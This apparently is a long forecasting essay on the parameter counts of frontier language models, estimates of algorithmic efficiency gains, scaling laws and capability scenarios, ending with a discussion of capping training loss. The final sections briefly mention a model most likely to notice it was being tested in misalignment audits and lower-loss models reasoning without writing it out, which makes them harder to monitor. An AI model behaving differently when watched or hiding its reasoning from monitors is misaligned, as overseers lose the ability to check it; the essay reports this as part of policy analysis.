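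On this account, companies that wanted fast output in 2024 would have struggled to sell a model much larger than a trillion parameters, and the limit has since risen about twentyfold. Hardware would then partly explain why models shrank and why they grew again. Nesov estimates that a feasible flagship for 2026 has about 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active, and suggests that Mythos 5 may be such a model. This is an informed guess about what Anthropic could build.

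Another method estimates a model's size from its factual recall. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, fitted a line to the scores of models with known sizes, and used it to estimate the sizes of closed models. The first version of the study put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers who sign as Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and got about 1.5 trillion.

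The original code raised negative scores to zero, which inflated the scores of small models that guess a lot. Scores then seemed to depend less on size than they do, so a high score implied an enormous model. About a tenth of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. The first version estimated 3.5 trillion parameters for o1 and 720 billion for GPT-4o, although the two apparently share a base model. Li has since changed the scoring and now reports only wide ranges, a factor of three in either direction. Benjamin and Lawrence regard their own figure as a sign of how fragile the method is, not as the true size.

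| Model | Released | Total parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion (all active) | published |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 1.8 trillion | outside estimate |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | estimate from price and speed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | estimate from price and speed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion (all active) | published |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | up to 4 or 5 trillion | outside estimate |
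| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 1 trillion | published |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | published |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 1.5 to 9.7 trillion | conflicting estimates |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2026 | about 10 trillion | outside guess |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about 10 trillion | rumor |

Nardo's forecast was right about the direction of size changes for most of the models that companies sold between late 2023 and 2025. Growth has since resumed, as Nardo expected. However, the leading models shrank one to two years later than Nardo predicted, and widespread growth beyond the old size came around 2026 instead of in the summer of 2023.

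The conclusion also depends on whether we count total or active parameters. Nardo's line reaches about 560 billion parameters for a typical model in April 2026. The largest open-weight models have two to three times that many in total, but Kimi's active count is far below the line if it has stayed near 33 billion.

### How much more efficient models became

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If developers needed 10²⁵ FLOP for a certain score last year and need 2.5 × 10²⁴ this year, efficiency has risen fourfold.

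The simplest way to estimate the rate of efficiency gains is to choose a score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. With few models, this can give absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Other researchers fit a statistical model to many releases at once, which gives steadier estimates but usually assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time.

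Epoch AI collected these estimates in February 2026. One comes from its own 2024 study of pretraining. Ho and colleagues derived a faster rate from their ability scale, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimated a still faster one. The forecaster Eli combined several methods in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the prices people pay to run models. It found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and it isolated the effect of better algorithms by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices.

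A few researchers have run experiments instead. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small models with old and new techniques and extrapolated the differences to 2023 levels of compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models with the combinations.

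| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 | public recipes and data, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | – | pretraining methods, 2012–2023 |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | pretraining |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | – | running open models |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 2 to 50 | mostly pretraining |
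| Eli | 6.3 times | – | several methods combined |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 | all training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 20 times | 2 to 200 | catching up with existing abilities |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who can see figures that outsiders can't, guessed in 2025 that efficiency gains were "maybe ~4x/year", according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

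The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Eli estimates that efficiency rose about 2.5 to 3.5 times a year on text prediction and knowledge tests, and more than tenfold on mathematics and coding. MIRI's rate describes how quickly later developers can match an ability that someone has already shown. That is easier than reaching a new level because they can learn from the first model's outputs.

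A deeper problem is that the efficiency gain in these experiments depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues account for a roughly 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with transformers trained by Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 352, switching to Hoffmann's rule contributes 3.7, and everything else they counted contributes only 2.6. The first two changes help more at larger scale, so with 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain might be only about twentyfold.

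Much of what looks like a stream of inventions may therefore be two old ones whose benefits grow with compute. The yearly rate of improvement then depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, while its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a constant factor of two. These figures are extrapolated across several orders of magnitude from models of at most 29 million parameters, so the exact multiples could easily be wrong.

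Patel and Han find that better data raised efficiency more than better models did. From 2019 to 2025, with 10¹⁹ FLOP, new datasets brought a 12-fold gain and new model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Together they raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two. Patel and Han tested only small models on fairly easy questions, and they left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Their rate is best read as a lower bound. They also warn that careful filtering may help large models less, since a large model has room for mediocre text that would crowd out better material in a small one.

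The 2022 forecasters quantified only one efficiency gain, the saving from a better balance between parameters and training text. They put it at a factor of three to four for PaLM, which agrees with the 3.7 that Gundlach and colleagues calculated. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because both calculations assume Hoffmann's law and compare it with models that may not have followed Kaplan's rule exactly. Still, "modest" was about the right description of this one-time gain.

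The forecast of modest efficiency gains was wrong on nearly every estimate if it meant all progress in efficiency. From April 2022 to December 2026, a rate of 1.57 a year compounds to a factor of 8, a rate of 3 to about 170, and a rate of 10 to almost 50,000. The last figure is hard to believe. Even Epoch AI, which prefers the rate of 10, finds it strange that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released about six years apart, should differ a million-fold in efficiency when their designs are so similar. A gain of one or two hundred times is easier to defend, and it is still far from modest. The forecast was right only if it meant gains from model design alone, which would be less than threefold at Patel and Han's rate of 1.24 a year for new recipes.

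### Were the models too large for their tasks?

Efficiency gains this large suggest that many older models had far more parameters than their tasks required. Developers can test this in several ways, each of which shows something slightly different.

In distillation, a small "student" model may train only on text that a larger "teacher" model generated. If the developer has access to the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn from those too. After "The kettle is", ordinary training gives the student only the actual next word, "boiling". A teacher might give "boiling" a probability of 0.25, "hot" 0.15 and "on" 0.10, so the student learns several plausible continuations at once. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

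That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation shows that the teacher was larger than necessary for use, but a developer still had to train it first. Distillation also does not let a developer surpass the best existing model with the same compute.

Pruning removes parts of a trained model that contribute little. Developers usually train the model further afterward to recover lost performance. They might delete single parameters that are close to zero, or whole layers. Because parameter count is roughly proportional to the number of layers, deleting 8 of 32 layers removes about a quarter of the parameters. Deleting single parameters saves less computation in practice, because ordinary chips still process the zeros left in their place.

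Quantization keeps every parameter but stores it less precisely. With 4 bits, a parameter can take only 16 values. If these are spread evenly between −1 and 1, they lie 0.133 apart, and a parameter of 0.30 becomes 0.333. A model with a trillion parameters shrinks from 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter to half a terabyte at 4. If the model works almost as well afterward, its parameters were more precise than necessary, but this is only weak evidence about whether it had too many of them.

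Newer small models show most clearly that older models were too large for tasks like the MMLU exams. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on these exams, with the same training compute and about a ninth of the parameters. Li repeats a widely cited comparison in which a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on such tests.

In the second comparison, model size fell tenfold in three years, far less than the "Densing Law" often used to explain it would imply. That law claims that ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, which would have shrunk models more than a thousandfold over the same period. More ordinary progress would be enough to produce a tenfold reduction. Under balanced scaling, methods would need to become about 4.6 times as efficient each year, or less if the developer overtrains the small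 model.

However, small models still know fewer facts than large ones. Li's questions test facts that a model can't work out, such as the year a minor university opened. Specifying one year out of 500 takes about nine bits. In earlier experiments, models stored roughly two to four bits of facts per parameter, so each such date takes up at least two or three parameters, and better reasoning can't reduce that number. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of size.

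Newer models scored no higher on factual knowledge than older ones of the same size. If factual knowledge had followed the Densing Law, the score should have risen by about 0.013 a month on a scale from 0 to 1, but the measured change was 0.001, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Benjamin and Lawrence, who criticized much else in the study, tried to overturn this result in several ways and failed. They add that it does not refute the law for reasoning, where models of a given size have improved a great deal. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted factual knowledge better than active parameters did, which helps explain why developers now build models with a very large number of parameters but few active ones.

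*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters for scholarly references on 24 topics, then checked whether the references existed and had the right details. Within three of the four model families, accuracy rose by 0.22 to 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each tenfold increase in size. Tripling a model would therefore add about 0.11. A topic would need roughly twenty times as much literature to produce the same gain. These figures are average slopes in the middle of the curve, and very small models or models that are already very accurate gain less.

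As language models get smaller, they lose rare facts first. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a small model has room for general rules and common knowledge, and that larger models use their extra parameters to store more specific facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of tested facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

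The same study suggests that storage matters less for the best models. Those models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. A larger model would have few facts of this kind left to store, so better recall would help more. Li's questions are harder, and even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer the most obscure ones.

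Breadth may also help with long tasks. Epoch AI expected small models to lose track of long contexts and miss complicated patterns. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, Anthropic's launch announcement, states that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. This is consistent with Epoch AI's expectation if Fable 5 is as large as outsiders believe, but Anthropic also trained it differently, which could explain the same result.

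The description "too large for the task" was therefore right for school-type exams, routine coding and other work that depends on general skills. A small model can do such work, and the gaps in its memory matter less if it can search documents that contain the facts. The description was wrong for tasks that require a model to know a great many uncommon facts unaided, which is also where GPT-4.5 improved most over GPT-4o.

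## What this implies for capabilities over the next year or two

Small models can now do much of what large ones did three years ago, but developers are still building very large models. How this affects the pace of AI depends on how much of each year's gain comes from size. Forecasters first debated a version of this question in 2022, when they disagreed about whether Chinchilla was a reason to expect powerful AI earlier or later.

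### The 2022 argument over timelines

Nardo gave two reasons to expect it sooner. Developers could improve their models at once by rebalancing parameters and text, without new ideas or more compute. And if a shortage of text was holding models back, they had a lot of room to improve, because people learn language from far less text than models do. Felix Hofstätter commented that progress could equally be slower if it depends on new ideas, since growth in computing power is more reliable. Nardo compared the situation to hearing that a friend has run the first half of a marathon in an hour and a half, then learning that her shoelaces were untied the whole way. Nardo argued that this should make you expect her to finish sooner, because her time is more impressive than it seemed and she may stop to tie them.

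Two other commenters disliked the comparison. Paradiddle objected that everyone knows how to tie a shoelace, whereas research programs can stall for years. Matt Goldenberg pointed out that Chinchilla showed large gains were available but had also used one of them up. The most pessimistic commenter, jacob_cannell, concluded that transformers used data too inefficiently to reach human-level general intelligence.

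Nardo also considered that progress might be slower, because Hoffmann's law predicts a higher loss than Kaplan's for most combinations of parameters and tokens, including very large ones. Nardo gave this little weight, since Kaplan's law has to fail at large scale anyway.

Some forecasters went further than Nardo and thought Chinchilla would speed up progress along a more productive path rather than limit it. They thought the first serious effort to improve data would probably find many gains, because few researchers had worked seriously on data while larger models kept bringing results.

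The people who expected faster progress have turned out to be closer to right. Rebalancing brought a one-time gain in efficiency, and efficiency has since kept improving by a factor of 1.6 to ten a year. In Patel and Han's small-scale tests, better data contributed more to that improvement than better model designs did. Hofstätter and Paradiddle were still right that nobody in 2022 could have counted on efficiency continuing to improve.

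Nardo ranked the arguments by confidence, putting faster exhaustion of data near the top and room to improve data efficiency at the bottom, but the data efficiency argument has held up best. If public text amounted to 3.2 trillion tokens, developers would use it up in December 2023 instead of May 2025. That figure was far too low, and by 2025 Alibaba had trained a model on 36 trillion tokens.

### How fast compute is growing

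Most estimates suggest that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown 3.5 to five times a year since 2022. If parameters and training tokens grow in proportion, model size grows with the square root of compute, so fourfold growth in compute would double model size each year.

| Growth in training compute per year | Growth in model size per year | Time to double size | Time to triple size |
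|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 18 months | 29 months |
| 4 times | 2 times | 12 months | 19 months |
| 5 times | 2.2 times | 10 months | 16 months |

The slowest rate is included because Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies can make training runs grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, by giving them a larger share of their chips or letting them run longer, but not indefinitely.

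The size of single training runs may already matter less than these rates suggest. According to 凤凰网, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including models that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan adds that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, though it would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

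The disclosure also casts doubt on the outside guess that Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion active parameters. With 10²⁶ FLOP, a model that size could train on at most 13 trillion tokens, or ten per active parameter, which would be very little for a mixture of experts. Either Mythos 5 is one of the exceptions or it is smaller than that guess.

### How fast scores are rising

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, while Ivanov, writing at the end of November, cites an Epoch AI trend of 16.6.

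The difference probably comes mostly from the end date. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154.0, a rise of about 12 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, 20 points more than Gemini 3 Pro in just under a year. A straight line from o1 to Fable 5.2 rises by 16.2 points a year, close to Ivanov's figure. A line that stops before the autumn's releases would be flatter. Bogaart and colleagues confirm that Fable 5.2 scored above the trend that held for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra.

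A change of method may also account for some of the gap. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of computing the index, so scores from 2025 and late 2026 may not be exactly comparable. A sensible central forecast is 14 to 17 points a year, with room for more given the 20-point gain of the past year.

Whether the faster pace will last depends partly on Anthropic, which now sets much of it. Nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic and OpenAI each sped up once, and that Anthropic was already improving slightly faster before then, so it is now the faster of the two. On this reading, Anthropic took the lead at the frontier in 2026, and nothing implies that the pace will double again.

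METR fitted a trend of 29 points a year to Anthropic's recent models on the company's internal version of the index. dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and favors a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR rejects a jump alone, but a jump plus a steeper slope also fits the data well. If that reading is right, a forecaster who extends 29 points a year would count the one-time jump again every year.

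OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732, according to 凤凰网, and Pachocki expects new transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI would pass through that range in February and March 2027. At the slower pace of the preceding years, it would reach 0.70 in spring 2028 and 0.68 a year later. If gw is right that OpenAI was clearing a backlog in 2026, the actual dates should fall between these two estimates.

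### What a doubling of size is worth

Take a balanced model with Grok 4's compute, which would have 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion training tokens. A year later, with four times the compute, the developer trains 4 trillion parameters on 82 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's refit of Hoffmann's law gives:

- parameter penalty: from 0.0254 to 0.0200 nats
- token penalty: from 0.0219 to 0.0170 nats

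The loss falls by 0.010 nats, and the larger size accounts for slightly more than half of that. For Chinchilla, the same step would have lowered the loss by 0.034 nats. The coefficients come from much smaller models, so these figures are only a rough guide to how returns shrink.

A developer could also keep the model at 2 trillion parameters and use all the extra compute to train on more text. That would lower the loss by 0.009 nats, nearly as much, but it would take 164 trillion tokens. Repeating this the following year would take 656 trillion tokens, about twice the estimated effective stock of public text. A developer at this scale therefore loses little by keeping the model the same size for a year, but after that, enlarging it becomes hard to avoid.

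By Ivanov's estimate, better base models account for 6.4 points of open models' yearly capability gain. If base models improved only through scaling, the lower loss from doubling their size would add about 3.4 of those points, or three months of progress at the open models' rate. If better methods also made compute three times as effective each year, the contribution from size would drop to about 2 points, or a little under two months of progress.

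This is a rough estimate, and it could easily be too low. It assumes that each hundredth of a nat is worth the same, whereas Pachocki thinks the later ones are worth more. It also treats post-training as independent of the base model, though the chess experiments suggest otherwise. But size would have to matter several times more than estimated to account for most of a year's progress.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicts test scores directly from the training budget rather than through the loss. It finds that the logarithm of a model's accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute if the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed. Suppose a model gets 60% of a test right and each fourfold increase in compute shrinks the logarithm by an illustrative 19%. If compute grows fourfold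 each year, the score rises steadily but unspectacularly, to 66% after one year and 71% after two.

Gains in ECI scores don't translate directly into useful work. Forecasters often convert these scores into the length of task a model can complete. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such conversions with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the converted lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap also grew between June and October 2026. A forecast of 17 more ECI points therefore applies to benchmarks, and real research work may improve much more slowly.

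### Three scenarios

The table starts from Fable 5.2's score of 174. The first row extends the 16.6-point trend. The second removes the 15% to 25% due to size in the calculation above. The third keeps only the gains at fixed loss, using the lower half of Ivanov's range.

| Scenario | ECI points per year | Best score, November 2027 | Best score, November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models keep growing and methods keep improving | 16.6 | 191 | 207 |
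| Size stalls, methods keep improving | 12 to 14 | 186 to 188 | 198 to 202 |
| Both slow down | 6 to 9 | 180 to 183 | 186 to 192 |

The hardware for larger models is arriving. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* predicted that OpenAI wouldn't have enough of Nvidia's newer racks for a larger flagship until mid to late 2026, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If models keep growing, the best ones would stay expensive, because doubling the active parameters doubles the compute for every token, and few companies could build them. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so Chinese developers would probably fall further behind.

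If model size stalls but methods keep improving, progress should be faster than in the 18 months when, according to SemiAnalysis, all of OpenAI's gains came from post-training on one base model. This time, base models would also improve through better data and training methods. Prices would fall fastest in this scenario, since a model of constant size gets cheaper to run as chips improve. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is already dropping faster than for any other transformative technology in history. More companies could also keep up, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $230 million at $4 per H100 chip-hour, which many large firms can afford. The leaders would still have an advantage, because the experiments needed to decide what to run cost more than the run itself.

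**Both slow down.** Reinforcement learning could run into limits. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in reasoning compute raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from roughly 20% to 80%. The line for reinforcement-learning compute was half as steep, so the same rise would take about ten thousand times the compute. Money is another limit, since a company pays around $10 billion a year to use a one-gigawatt system, but it seems more likely to slow progress after 2028 than before. Developers may also slow down on purpose. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Even if both slowed, scores would rise about as fast as they did before reasoning models, prices would keep falling, and open-weight developers would have time to catch up.

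The third scenario looks least likely for 2027, because OpenAI and Anthropic already have stronger models than the ones they sell. Anthropic's best internal model scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's own scale, which is about three months of progress at METR's rate. Choosing between the other two scenarios is harder, but their capability forecasts differ by only three to five points after a year, less than the seven-point uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score alone.

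All three rows could also be too low. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

### Capping loss to slow AI down

Pachocki published OpenAI's model losses as part of a proposal that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can monitor AI behavior better. One possible milestone is a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

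A loss cap has an advantage over a compute cap because it would also cover models that get better at prediction through clever methods rather than more compute. Most of the 2026 Claude models fall below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning, the stage when some of the risky behavior may appear.

A cap on loss would not restrict post-training. If Ivanov's estimate holds for closed models, developers under a cap would take about 23 months to make the progress they now make in a year, with a confidence interval of 16 months to almost three years. A loss limit of 0.89 in early 2025 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's index.

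Ivanov says a cap on model size would at most halve the rate of progress, but it would slow progress more than that if post-training needs ever better base models. Nobody has tested this on a frontier model.

Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90 nats. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second appears to be inside Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens would solve this.

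Deliberate distortion would be harder to prevent. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable. Kaplan's more realistic worries, which 凤凰网 sets out, are that a developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train on a somewhat different objective, and finish with a worse loss but an equally good product. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. To make a model look worse on the ECI, however, a developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about it.

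Kaplan also fears that a cap would push developers toward small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Anthropic put four models of increasing strength through similar post-training and ran automated audits for misaligned behavior. Scores improved from 3.19 for the weakest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to notice it was being tested. However, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

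Capabilities might jump when a temporary cap ends. Lorica notes Anthropic's point that laboratories could spend the wait finding better ways to train. They would then have a backlog of untried methods when the cap rose, much as gw thinks OpenAI had in early 2026. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures taken after training, including the ECI and the share of AI research done by AI. A developer might also wait some days before using a new internal model for AI research.

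### Figures that would tell the scenarios apart

Companies could settle the question of size most directly by publishing total parameters, active parameters and the number of training tokens, but OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to do so soon. The next Chinese open-weight models will show whether those models are still getting larger. For closed models, price and speed are a rough guide to size. A new flagship that is both faster and cheaper than Astra on the same hardware probably has fewer active parameters.

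The plot of loss against training compute that Raschka asked for would help separate the effects of scale and method. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that Anthropic's recent models reach a lower loss than its older ones would have with the same compute, but the statement that most runs used less than 10²⁶ FLOP is too vague to plot.

A forecaster could detect the third scenario by watching loss and the ECI together. If loss stayed flat while ECI scores rose by 6 to 9 points a year, that would mean all the progress was coming from post-training. Ivanov could also rerun the regression on models released after July 2026. The earliest useful number may be OpenAI's next base-model loss. A value below 0.70 by spring 2027 would show that the fast decline of 2026 had continued, while one still above 0.72 would suggest that most of the backlog was gone.
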